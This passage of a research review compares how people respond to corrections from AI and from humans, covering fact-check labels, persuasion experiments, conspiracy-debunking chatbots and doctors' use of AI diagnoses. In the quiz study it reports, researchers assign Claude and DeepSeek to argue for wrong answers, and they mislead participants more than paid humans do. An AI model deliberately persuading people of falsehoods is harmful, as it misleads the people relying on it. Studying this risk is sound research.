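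Hegemann (2025), in *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement*, reached a different conclusion about conservatives. She showed Republicans fictional posts endorsing real statements by Donald Trump, most of them false, and let them react, comment or repost. AI labels reduced engagement with false posts more than labels from independent fact-checkers, which had no reliable effect. Fact-check labels of all kinds cut engagement with misleading posts by only 1.8 percentage points, from 57.5%. Lower engagement doesn't necessarily mean weaker belief, since people might stop sharing a post only to avoid embarrassment.

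Hegemann notes that a 2020 study found the opposite, that AI fact-checks made Republicans more likely to share false information. Republicans may have grown more used to AI since then, or the results may differ because the two experiments worked differently.

### Credibility ratings give a less favourable picture

When researchers ask people what they think of fact-checks, people often like AI ones less than human ones. In *Fact-Checking Misinformation in the Age of AI*, Zhang, Fang and Pan (2026) asked 480 people to assess fact-checks from a human, an AI or both working together. People rated the AI fact-checks lower in quality and viewed them more negatively, even though these fact-checks also prompted them to think of machines as objective and precise. Attributing the fact-check to a human and an AI working together raised its perceived quality.

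How an AI argues seems to affect its credibility. *AI Claims Authority* (Chen, Dai and Mou, 2026) varied whether a correction came from a human, an AI or both, and whether it rested on evidence or on authority. The AI lost credibility when it appealed to authority, though less so among people who strongly believed that machines are objective and among those with more authoritarian personalities. If appeals to authority also make an AI's corrections less likely to change beliefs, an AI has more reason than a human expert to show its evidence.

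Showing evidence may also have a drawback. In *When an AI Says It Is False*, Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026) varied how a fact-checker reached its verdict. One version checked claims against evidence, another looked for telltale features of fake news, and a third gave no explanation. The 291 participants understood the evidence-based approach better than the feature-based one. But the evidence-based approach also made them more likely to think that an algorithm lacks the human judgement the job needs, which affected how much they trusted the fact-checker. Perhaps people see weighing evidence as a human skill and think machines are better suited to spotting patterns.

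An earlier experiment by Myojung Chung and colleagues, which the Institute for Public Relations summarises, is unusual because it varied both the source of the correction and whether it was politically welcome. Its 645 American participants read misinformation about Democrats or Republicans, then a correction from human experts, an AI, a crowd of users, or experts and an AI together. People rated corrections as less credible when they cleared the opposing party of a false accusation. This partisan bias persisted with corrections from human experts but was significantly weaker with those from an AI or the crowd.

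The bias was weaker under the AI label, whereas it should have been stronger if people especially resisted unwelcome messages from machines. Perhaps people find it harder to accuse a machine of working for the other party. DiGiuseppe and Robison show that this advantage could be fragile, since a short warning led many people to suspect an AI of exactly that. Chung and colleagues measured how credible participants found the fact-check, so participants may have found an AI's correction fair without believing the original accusation any less.

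Ratings and effects also differ outside fact-checking. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports an experiment in which a random sample of UK adults read the same text, half of them with an AI label. The label made the text seem less accurate but had limited other effects. The negative ratings of AI fact-checks are therefore compatible with the finding that these fact-checks lowered belief at least as much as human ones.

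### Does conversation make the label matter less?

Labelling a correction as AI might weaken it a lot in a short fact-check but very little in a conversation. Someone who reads "false, according to an AI" has little to judge except the AI, while someone who has argued with it for several minutes can judge its reasons.

The results don't follow that pattern. The largest discount so far, 43%, comes from the conversations in *Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs*. The policy messages allowed no reply, yet the label hardly affected them, and the AI label made short fact-checks *more* effective among progressives. Persuasion itself doesn't depend on a conversation either. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) found that a single tailored message kept an estimated 79% of the effect of a full AI dialogue on conspiracy beliefs, while telling the AI to avoid facts and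 reasoned argument removed most of the effect. However, their participants always knew the source was an AI, so the study doesn't show what makes people overlook the label. Testing that would take an experiment that randomised both the label and the format.

The quality of the evidence is a more promising explanation than the back-and-forth. It would explain why the label had only a small effect on the well-argued policy messages and in the experiment by Boissin and colleagues, and why an AI loses credibility when it appeals to authority. What counts as good evidence may depend on the audience. Zhu, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Citation Choices in AI-Generated Fact-Checking*, found that when false news suited one party, an AI's verdict corrected that party's supporters better if it cited sources from their own side.

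Evidence cannot fully explain the discrepancy, because the health conversations also contained plenty of it. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. Even if the label effect that Boissin and colleagues estimated was as large as their p-value allows, it would be about 4.5 points smaller than the one in the health experiment, a difference of roughly 2.2 standard errors. The subject may matter, since people might want a human's judgement more on medicine than on a supposed government cover-up. The wording of the human label may also matter, because "expert" leaves open who or what is speaking.

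## Does a real AI change minds as well as a real person does?

Outside label experiments, a person's correction is worded differently from an AI's and is usually shorter. Someone arguing with a friend about a supposedly stolen election may remember two or three relevant facts and need a minute to type each one. A language model can answer the friend's exact point within a second, with names, dates and figures. So even if the AI label makes a correction less persuasive, an AI could still change more minds than a person would.

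*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured this total effect in four preregistered experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a person who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and the researchers told them to rely on information.

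The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard. They included ordinary online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, professional canvassers and debaters. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

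| Human persuaders | Points they moved people | AI's lead in points | Discount that would erase the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 | 64% |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 | 46% |
| Tournament's best performers | 7.2 | 5.6 | 44% |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 | 36% |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 | 30% |

AI was more persuasive than every human group by a statistically significant margin. Among participants who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

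Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether they were talking to a human or an AI, or ask them to guess, so the results leave out some of the effect of an AI label. The last column of the table shows how much a label would have to reduce the AI's persuasiveness for the humans to match it. In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, an AI label on policy messages reduced their effect by about a tenth, which would leave the AI ahead of everyone. The 43% reduction from the conversations about health conspiracies would put it behind the debaters and roughly level with the tournament's best performers. Applying the full 43% may underestimate the AI, because the results already include any discount from participants who suspected they were talking to one. Some must have, since its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second.

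### More information, faster

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write. To see how much length and speed mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they slowed some of the AI persuaders to human speed and cut their messages to human length. They also gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool, which showed how far each of their earlier conversations had moved people and what the AI would have written in their place.

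Coaching made the debaters 1.0 point more persuasive, which was not a significant improvement. Limiting the AI had a much larger effect, making it 4.2 points less persuasive. The difference between the limited AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

Participants also rated the slower AI as more human-like, yet it persuaded them less. If seeming artificial had been a serious handicap, seeming more human should have helped the slower version, but any such gain was smaller than the loss from saying less.

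The researchers attribute AI's persuasive advantage to its making more factual claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. The number of claims closely predicted how persuasive each group of persuaders was, and after adjusting for it, AI and humans did not differ significantly. But the researchers didn't randomly assign the number of claims, and the restrictions changed speed and length together, so it isn't clear which of these mattered most.

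The tie with the coached debaters also complicates this explanation. Coaching led the debaters to make 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies a total of fewer than five. Yet they changed minds about as much as an AI that made about 12. Perhaps each extra claim adds less than the one before, the debaters chose better claims, or people gave each of the AI's claims less weight.

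### Steering people to right and wrong answers

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tests factual correction more closely than studies of policy views do. Its questions have verifiable answers, whereas someone who opposes a policy isn't necessarily mistaken. In the experiment, 888 people took a ten-question quiz and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, while the rest chatted with either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. The human persuaders earned a bonus when they succeeded.

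People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the answers right. The table shows how the others did.

| Persuader | When arguing for the right answer | When arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 82.4% (+12.2 points) | 55.1% (−15.1 points) |
| Paid human | 78.0% (+7.8 points) | 62.4% (−7.8 points) |

Only about 30% of answers would have been wrong without help, so there was more room to mislead people than to correct them. This may help explain why Claude seems better at misleading. Assuming that true arguments talked nobody out of a right answer and false ones talked nobody into one, Claude corrected about 41% of the answers that would have been wrong, and the humans corrected 26%. Claude's false arguments changed 22% of the answers that would have been right to wrong ones, compared with 11% for the humans. Claude was more influential than the humans in both directions, but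 true arguments had an advantage over false ones.

AI's lead in correcting people also depends on the model. In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, people followed the AI's truthful advice 91.9% of the time, not significantly more than the 89.8% for human persuaders in the first experiment. DeepSeek was significantly better than the humans at misleading people. This comparison is weaker than the one with Claude because the human and AI groups came from different experiments.

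The quiz takers knew their partner could be "another human participant or an AI", and many could probably tell which. Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the humans about 14. On the first question, quiz takers were about 13 percentage points more likely to follow Claude than a human, but this lead shrank by about a point with each question. The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer.

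People also seemed to lose more trust in the AI than in a human after a bad argument. Quiz takers who had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one followed Claude 60.5% of the time after that, compared with 72.6% otherwise. For human partners, the rates were almost identical, at 59.1% and 60.0%. This resembles algorithm aversion, in which people lose trust in a machine after seeing it make a mistake. Even after the bad argument, though, people followed Claude about as often as they followed humans.

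The experiment with photographs of faces found almost no such loss of trust. However, its AI was usually right, whereas Claude argued for a falsehood on about half the questions. An AI that is usually right may be able to contradict people without losing influence, although the two tasks differ in many other ways.

Even the quiz is a mild test of how people respond to unwelcome corrections, because true corrections helped participants earn money and few people would mind giving up a wrong guess at a trivia question.

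### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories

People usually have more invested in a conspiracy theory. The debunking dialogues that Boissin and colleagues relabelled come from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024). The procedure was much the same, except that participants argued with the language model GPT-4 Turbo for three rounds, about eight minutes on average, and a control group chatted with the AI about a neutral subject, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

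In the original article, which covered 2,190 believers, the conversations reduced belief by about 20%. In the first of its two main experiments, confidence fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group, and 27.4% of participants ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. In the second, the fall was 12.3 points. The conversations also worked, though less well, on people who rated the theory as extremely important to their worldview.

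Everyone in these experiments knew they were talking to an AI. The more participants trusted generative AI, the more they changed their minds, but even among those with minimal trust in it, the estimated reductions ranged from 6.7 to 13.6 points. Trust in institutions also predicted larger effects, so the people who were hardest for the AI to persuade might also have been hard for a human to persuade.

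The journal *Science* has since attached a warning to the article. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error added extra rows to the public dataset. The corrected data, which Costello and colleagues released in September 2026, reduce the main sample to 2,044 believers but still show a fall in belief of about 20% that persists for two months. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College. These experiments are particularly useful because members of the original team took part in many of the other replications.

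Some of those replications tested charged beliefs. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, recruited 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 US presidential election. An AI that responded to each person's own claim lowered their confidence in it more than a simple statement that it was incorrect did. The strongest believers changed most, though they also had the most room to change. The method also worked in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues.

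The effect is smaller when the AI has less evidence to use. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) recruited people who believed conspiracy theories about the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump or the September 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk, within days of each event. Talking to the AI reduced belief by about 7 points compared with an unrelated conversation. It also reduced belief more than a written list of the known facts did, by 5.6 points in the Trump experiment and 6.5 in the Kirk one. In the Trump experiment, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the AI relied less on evidence and more on urging caution and asking questions.

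In *Just the Facts*, the effect also survived telling participants that the AI was trying to persuade them and halving the length of its replies. This can be consistent with the finding that AI's advantage comes from saying more. Hackenburg and colleagues cut the AI's messages much further, by about four-fifths, and also slowed them down. Half of a long, well-targeted reply may still contain the facts that matter most to the reader.

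These experiments do not test whether AI is better than people at this kind of correction, because no participant argued with a real person. They argued with an AI, read a short text or talked about something else. The AI may well be better than most people, since few people know the details of every conspiracy theory. The quiz did compare AI with real people on matters of fact, but it covered beliefs that participants could easily give up. The direct evidence that AI matches or beats humans is therefore weakest for the errors that people most want to keep.

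### How long the change lasts

Costello and colleagues checked whether participants in their first experiment returned to their old view after the conversation with the AI. They recontacted them after ten days and again after two months, and found no significant return towards the original belief. About 14% did not complete the follow-up, but even if all of them had gone back to their original level of belief, the average reduction would still have been 12.7 points.

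The effects of the policy arguments faded much more. Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 participants for their views again five to ten months after the conversations. Among these participants, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. AI was still ahead, but by only 1.5 points. There was no sign that the AI's effect had faded faster than the humans', as it should have if people had accepted its arguments only superficially.

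The longer delay may explain why so much less of the effect remained than in the conspiracy experiments. The subject could also matter, because people keep hearing new arguments about policies, while someone who has learned why a photograph of the moon landing looks odd may never hear a better case for the hoax. The two projects had no follow-up interval in common, so the evidence can't separate these explanations.

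Correcting one belief has mixed effects on later ones. Two months after discussing the first attempt on Trump's life with the AI, people had about half the odds of believing that the truth about a second attempt would stay hidden from most people. But Costello, Rabb and colleagues found no such benefit in the Kirk experiment when participants judged a later shooting at a church, although their general belief in conspiracies was 3.3 points lower. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), participants judged misinformation 21 points more accurately with an AI's help, but by the fourth week, their accuracy in judging new items without help right after using the AI had fallen by 15.3 points.

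### When people can walk away

All these experiments used volunteers, most of them paid, who had agreed to take part before anyone contradicted them. A chatbot's user can close the window, change the subject or try a more agreeable chatbot. Costello and colleagues doubt that many committed conspiracy believers would choose to talk to a debunking AI.

A little evidence suggests that people do not end conversations with an AI sooner than with a human. Participants in the policy experiments could stop after two exchanges. They averaged 6.5 exchanges with the AI, 6.4 with the AI slowed to human speed, and 4.7 with the coached debaters. But they were paid about £12 an hour and had not been warned that they might be arguing with an AI.

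The human persuaders in these studies were also strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI's lead may not extend to people whom the audience already knows and trusts, such as friends or doctors. A friend who is less persuasive than an AI could still have a larger average effect if more people hear the friend out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI moves everyone who hears it out by 13 points and a friend moves them by 8. If 90% of people hear the friend out, only half hear the AI out, and the rest do not change, the average shift is 7.2 points for the friend and 6.5 for the AI.

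## Are medical corrections from AI discounted more?

The 43% discount in *Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs* is the strongest evidence that people take medical corrections less seriously when they come from an AI. Paul Ballot and colleagues recruited people in the United States and the United Kingdom who had negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine. Each participant described a conspiracy theory about COVID-19, explained what had convinced them of it and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Those who were at least 50% confident stayed in the study. They either had three rounds of debate with the language model Claude Sonnet 4, which tried to lower their confidence, or chatted with it about their experiences with the fire department as a control group.

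In the final sample, 185 people knew they were debating an AI. Another 182 believed they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. To make this believable, the researchers invented backstories, added delays and spelling mistakes, and ran the study only during office hours. A second copy of Claude rewrote the replies in a more human tone for both groups, so that they would read similar text.

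Compared with the 187 people in the control group, confidence fell by 7.9 points under the AI label and 13.8 points under the human label. None of the invented humans had medical expertise, and which one participants thought they were talking to made no difference, so expert status is unlikely to explain the gap.

Fewer people also seemed to change sides under the AI label. After the debate, 12% of the AI-labelled group and 18% of the human-labelled group had dropped below 50% confidence, compared with under 1% of the control group. The difference between the labels was not statistically significant, but this is weak evidence against a discount, because the measure ignores how far everyone else moved and, with groups of this size, the margin of error on the 6-point difference is about 7 points.

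The AI-labelled correction still worked well despite the discount, reducing confidence by 0.63 standard deviations. For comparison, the average effect of correcting health misinformation on social media was 0.40 in an earlier meta-analysis.

### The people who saw through the human label

Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, about a third of the otherwise eligible participants given the human label. They did not filter the AI-labelled group in this way. The researchers acknowledge that they may have kept the most gullible people. The excluded participants resembled the others in initial confidence, age and education, and adjusting for a difference in gender did not change the result, but none of these traits measures how suspicious or stubborn someone is.

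If the doubters were people whom no correction would have moved, whatever its label, the AI-labelled group should contain a similar share of them. Its average fall of 7.9 points would then have come entirely from the other two-thirds, who must have moved about 11.6 points on average. That implies a rough discount of only 15% from the 13.8 points in the human-labelled group. If the doubters were as easy to persuade as everyone else, the discount would still be 43%. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, although sampling error widens the range at both ends.

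Removing the discount altogether requires an odder assumption, that the correction made the doubters about 4 points *more* confident in their conspiracy theory. People guessing ages from photographs almost never moved away from an AI's answer like this, though they had much less reason to.

The delays that the researchers added to make the human label believable are another possible problem. In Morris and Maes's coding tutorial, a longer wait for feedback was enough to change how people worked. Some of the apparent effect of believing that a human was responding may come from having more time to think.

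Ballot and colleagues had preregistered the opposite prediction because they expected people to be less defensive with a machine. This makes the result more credible, since they had no motive to look for an analysis that favoured the human label. But it also means that they worked out their explanations for the discount after seeing it.

### Personal relevance or growing distrust?

Boissin and colleagues used a similar method and found no significant effect of the label. Ballot and colleagues suggest that health beliefs matter more to people personally. Someone who has refused a vaccine has more at stake in whether it is dangerous than most people have in who killed John F. Kennedy. In the original debunking experiments by Costello and colleagues, only about 8% of participants discussed a health conspiracy, while 15% discussed Kennedy's assassination.

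It isn't clear why higher stakes should make the label matter more. Established theories of persuasion predict the opposite: people who care about a question focus more on the arguments and less on who makes them. Ballot and colleagues point to a newer theory, in which people who badly want the right answer treat the source as evidence too. The two experiments can't distinguish between these theories because neither varied how much the belief mattered to people.

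They also suggest that people have become warier of chatbots. They collected their data later than Boissin and colleagues, after more bad press and disappointing experiences with AI. Their participants did see the AI as less neutral and more threatening than the supposed human, but they gave these ratings after the debate, so they may have marked the AI down because it had just argued against them. The invented humans may also have seemed unusually neutral, since a trainee practising difficult conversations has no obvious stake in the outcome.

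If either explanation is right, an experiment run today should find a discount for vaccines. It should also find one for the Kennedy assassination if growing distrust is responsible, but little or none if personal relevance is.

### Health authorities, anonymous users and nurses

Other medical experiments that varied the source label give less support to a large discount. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How corrective messages persuade in AI era*, showed 543 adults in China a false claim that pregnant women should avoid the flu vaccine, followed by a correction. They attributed the correction to the chatbot DeepSeek, to China's National Health Commission or to an unspecified online source. Half the participants read a one-sided correction, which gave only evidence that the vaccine is safe, and half read a two-sided one, which first acknowledged common worries and then rebutted them. The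 table shows how strongly participants then believed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that pregnant women can safely have the vaccine.

| Source label | One-sided correction | Two-sided correction |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 5.09 | 5.56 |
| National Health Commission | 5.66 | 5.81 |
| Unspecified online source | 5.26 | 5.59 |

Belief was significantly higher under the Commission's label than under DeepSeek's, by 0.41 points. It was also 0.31 points higher under the Commission's label than under the unspecified source, while DeepSeek and the unspecified source did not differ significantly. The gap seems to arise more because the official label raised belief than because the AI label lowered it, much like the expert's advantage that Goel and colleagues found.

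Two-sided corrections, which acknowledge people's worries, worked slightly better overall. The improvement looks largest for DeepSeek, at 0.47 points compared with 0.15 for the Commission, but that difference could easily be due to chance. There is no good evidence yet that acknowledging people's worries helps an AI more than it helps a health authority.

The experiment cannot provide a percentage discount because no group read the false claim without a correction. If such a group had averaged 4.5, the correction would have raised belief by about 1.2 points under the Commission's label and 0.8 under DeepSeek's, a discount of roughly a third. If the group had averaged 3, the discount would have been only about 15%. Xu and colleagues also did not measure what participants believed beforehand, and many may have been glad to read that the vaccine is safe.

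AI does at least as well when compared with an anonymous internet user, who has much less authority than a health ministry. Tang, Burston and colleagues (2025), in *Parental Perceptions of Dynamic Exchanges of Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Misinformation and Corrections*, ran an experiment with 1,576 American parents, excluding those whose eligible children were already fully vaccinated against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes most cervical cancers. In a mock-up of Reddit, some parents saw a user claim that the vaccine increases the risk of multiple sclerosis and other autoimmune diseases. The same correction then appeared under the name of either a bot called "AI_checker" or another user.

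Parents who saw the bot's correction had more accurate beliefs than a control group that saw no correction (3.53 vs. 3.26 on a five-point scale). Those who saw the user's correction averaged 3.34, which was not significantly better than the control group. The difference between the bot and the user was also not significant, but the bot's lead of 0.19 points has a margin of error of about 0.22, so the bot is unlikely to have done much worse than the user.

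Only 46% to 60% of the parents could say who had posted the first correction, so for many of them the label can't have mattered much. They also saw a stranger being contradicted, which is easier to take than being contradicted yourself. When another user objected that children don't need the vaccine because they aren't having sex, a further correction made no significant difference to belief in either claim, whether it came from a bot or a person.

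*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) came closer to testing whether people resist AI more when its message contradicts what they think. The study showed 1,502 American adults health advice written for fictional patients and attributed it to a human nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. Some of the advice matched common expectations, such as cutting down on saturated fat to lower cholesterol. Some was accurate but surprising, such as eating full-fat dairy and cutting down on carbohydrates.

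Participants rated the human nurse's advice as more credible (3.53 out of 5) than advice from the AI nurse (3.13) or ChatGPT (3.21). They also rated surprising advice as less credible than expected advice (3.12 compared with 3.46), but the drop was about the same whether the advice came from the human nurse or either AI. The same was true when participants rated whether the patient should follow the advice. This suggests that people generally prefer medical advice from humans, and that this preference is no stronger when the advice contradicts common sense.

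But surprising advice is not always unwelcome. In one scenario, a patient with chest discomfort learned that the cause was probably acid reflux, not a heart attack, which would relieve most people. Participants also judged advice given to someone else, so they had no mistake of their own to admit.

Landrum and colleagues cite an earlier experiment, published by Reis and colleagues in 2024, that also found a preference for humans. It compared medical advice from a chatbot, a physician and a physician working with AI, and participants were suspicious of AI's involvement. Like many studies from that period, it measured opinions of advice rather than whether anyone gave up a mistaken belief.

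The preference may also be weaker among people who distrust medicine. In Landrum and colleagues' experiment, people who were more sceptical of doctors rated the AI nurse as more competent, although the correlation was small (0.18) and they did not rate ChatGPT as more competent. Ballot and colleagues recruited vaccine sceptics, but none of their invented humans was a doctor or nurse. The discount might have been smaller if they had compared Claude with a supposed doctor.

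### Chatbots and leaflets

A health service that wants to correct vaccine myths seldom has a trained persuader for every parent, but it usually has leaflets. "Comparing a chatbot to nothing isn't really a fair test," Sharath Chandra Guntuku says in Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools*. He is the senior author of a trial that compared a chatbot with existing public health tools.

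That trial, reported in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025), randomly assigned 1,297 parents of children who had not, or might not have, received the HPV vaccine to one of four groups. One group read official health material and two talked to GPT-4o, each for at least three minutes. In one chatbot group, GPT-4o gave its usual long answers; in the other, it gave short, conversational ones. The fourth group received nothing. Parents then rated how likely they were to vaccinate their child within a year.

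Compared with receiving nothing, the official material raised this rating by 0.53 standard deviations, the usual chatbot by 0.48 and the conversational one by 0.33. After 45 days, only the official material still had a detectable effect (0.17 standard deviations). None of the three increased the number of parents who said their child had been vaccinated.

The chatbot did no better than the official leaflets, despite advantages that should have helped it. The researchers told it each parent's main reason for not vaccinating, and in its usual style it wrote more, about 820 words against 589 to 680 in the leaflets. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with human debaters, saying more seemed to explain much of AI's lead. A discount on AI could partly explain why the chatbot had no lead here, since the leaflets carried the authority of bodies such as Britain's National Health Service. But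 the leaflets may simply have been well written.

Parents assigned a chatbot also dropped out more often. Of the roughly 324 parents in each group, 39 assigned the usual chatbot and 33 assigned the conversational one opened the survey but gave no final rating, compared with 9 assigned the official material. They may have disliked the chatbot, or using it may just have taken more effort than reading a page of text.

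A larger trial found no sign that chatbots put people off more than brochures do. *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents’ HPV Vaccine Intent* reports on 7,368 Americans who were unsure about the vaccine or opposed to it. The dropout rate was 11.9% for conversations with GPT-4 Turbo and 14.2% for people assigned a brochure from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The chatbot raised intention to vaccinate a son by 9.7 points out of 100, and the brochure raised it by 8.0. For a daughter, the increases were 7.7 and 5.5. The differences between the chatbot and the brochure were not significant for either sons or daughters.

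However, the chatbot was more likely than the brochure to produce very large changes (over 30 points). Perhaps a brochure persuades everyone a little, while a chatbot can resolve the one objection that was holding somebody back. This might also explain why a chatbot did better in *Critically examining the potential for Generative AI conversations to reduce vaccine skepticism*, whose 743 participants were all vaccine sceptics. Three rounds of conversation with ChatGPT lowered confidence in their sceptical beliefs by 6.4%, while a fact sheet rebutting common myths lowered it by less than 1.9%.

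Chatbot programmes can also change what people do. In *Effects of a smartphone-based chatbot intervention on influenza and COVID-19 vaccine uptake*, a trial among South Asians in Hong Kong, about 68% of the chatbot group got a flu vaccination within three months, compared with 2% of the control group. A gap that wide probably has causes besides the chatbot's arguments, and it is little evidence of how a human adviser would have done.

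### When an AI contradicts the doctor

An AI can also tell patients that their doctor may be wrong. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Disagrees*, studied this with 135 American adults, who discussed the stress in their lives with "Dr. Alex", a language model playing a human doctor. Dr. Alex recommended cognitive behavioural therapy, a common talking treatment, and then offered a second opinion from an AI assistant called CareBot, which either agreed or disagreed.

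Tutella (2026), in *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors*, reports that when an AI disagreed with a doctor, the medical question seemed more uncertain to patients, which lowered their trust in the doctor. The effect on uncertainty was especially strong among people who see machines as more accurate and objective than humans, as the machine heuristic would predict. When the AI agreed, the recommendation seemed more credible, but the doctor seemed lazier for having consulted it.

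The experiment doesn't show that patients trust AI over doctors. It didn't include a second opinion from a human, which might have unsettled patients just as much or more. The doctor, Dr. Alex, was also an AI, and the disagreement raised uncertainty only among people who found Dr. Alex human-like. CareBot also contradicted the doctor's judgement rather than the patients' own, so they had little to lose by accepting that the doctor might be wrong.

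### How often do clinicians change their diagnosis?

Doctors often accept corrections from AI, even though they have more reason to defend a diagnosis because it reflects on their competence. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear conditions from images, saw an AI's diagnosis and could then change their own. The AI's diagnosis differed from theirs in 499 of 1,300 assessments, and they adopted it in 79% of those cases. Professors did so less often (66%) than senior trainees (84%) or junior trainees (80%).

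Rejecting the AI's answer was usually a mistake. Clinicians who did so reached the right diagnosis only 32% of the time, compared with 96% for those who accepted it. Even the professors were right in only 11 of the 26 cases in which they overruled the AI.

Clinicians were less willing to change their minds in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of Barrett's oesophagus (an abnormal change in the lining of the gullet). In 16% of cases, examiners disregarded a correct suggestion from the AI and got the diagnosis wrong. A correct suggestion turned a wrong diagnosis into a right one in only 8% of cases, and non-experts were more likely than experts to benefit.

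Resistance may fade as doctors get used to a system. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examined five years of scans taken after the introduction of an AI that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. When the AI reported a clot, radiologists disagreed in nearly 30% of cases at first, but in about 13% by the second year. They may have learned when to believe the AI, or become more willing to defer to it. Improvements in the software could also explain the drop.

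Those three studies did not compare AI with a human adviser. *Would Your Doctor Take AI's Advice* summarises an earlier experiment that did. The researchers asked 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine to diagnose chest X-rays, with advice labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert. Radiologists rated the AI-labelled advice as worse, but both groups diagnosed more accurately after good advice under either label. Bad advice also misled both groups under either label, and 27% of the radiologists and 41% of the other doctors gave a wrong diagnosis after receiving it.

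This matches Vodrahalli and colleagues' finding that 37 dermatologists revised their answers equally often under either label. But the X-ray experiment is a weak test of how doctors respond to being contradicted, because they received the advice with the X-ray, before they had committed to a diagnosis. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems* notes that doctors often consult a colleague only after reviewing the case themselves, and then discuss it back and forth.

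In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) measured doctors' judgements before and after advice, and found that they heavily discounted advice from AI. The 372 Danish family doctors read about patients with symptoms of a urinary tract infection, estimated the chance of a bacterial infection and then saw a test result. For some doctors, the result came from a urine dipstick, a cheap chemical test they use routinely. For others, it came from an AI that analysed patient data. The researchers told them the accuracy of each, which was identical. Doctors revised their estimates 41% less after the AI's result, and about a third of them largely ignored it.

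The doctors responded to the AI's positive results roughly as they should have, but gave its negative results too little weight. A negative dipstick is more informative than a positive one, because the test detects 81% of infections but correctly clears only 58% of patients without one. By the rules of probability, a doctor who thinks an infection is 60% likely should raise that estimate to 74% after a positive result and lower it to 33% after a negative one. The doctors allowed for this difference with the dipstick but not with the AI. They were also more likely to prescribe antibiotics after a negative result from the AI than after a negative dipstick.

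A negative result contradicts a doctor who already suspects an infection, so this could be a sign of resistance to unwelcome news from AI. Huang and colleagues favour the simpler explanation that doctors have learned from training and experience what a negative dipstick means, but have no such rule for a new AI tool. The 41% figure is close to the 43% in the experiment on COVID-19 conspiracies, but the two measure different things. The comparison here was between AI and a familiar test, rather than a human colleague, and doctors might have been equally wary of an unfamiliar test that didn't involve AI.

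How the AI presents its answer also affects whether doctors follow it, including when it is wrong. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, doctors followed a wrong diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time when the AI put it at the top of a list of possible diagnoses, compared with 25% to 31% when the AI gave its standard answer or reasoned step by step.

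Patients may be easier to mislead than doctors. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which an AI's explanations improved laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI argued convincingly for the wrong answer. Some reluctance to accept a chatbot's correction can protect patients who lack medical training.

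## Do students and teachers act on critical feedback from AI?

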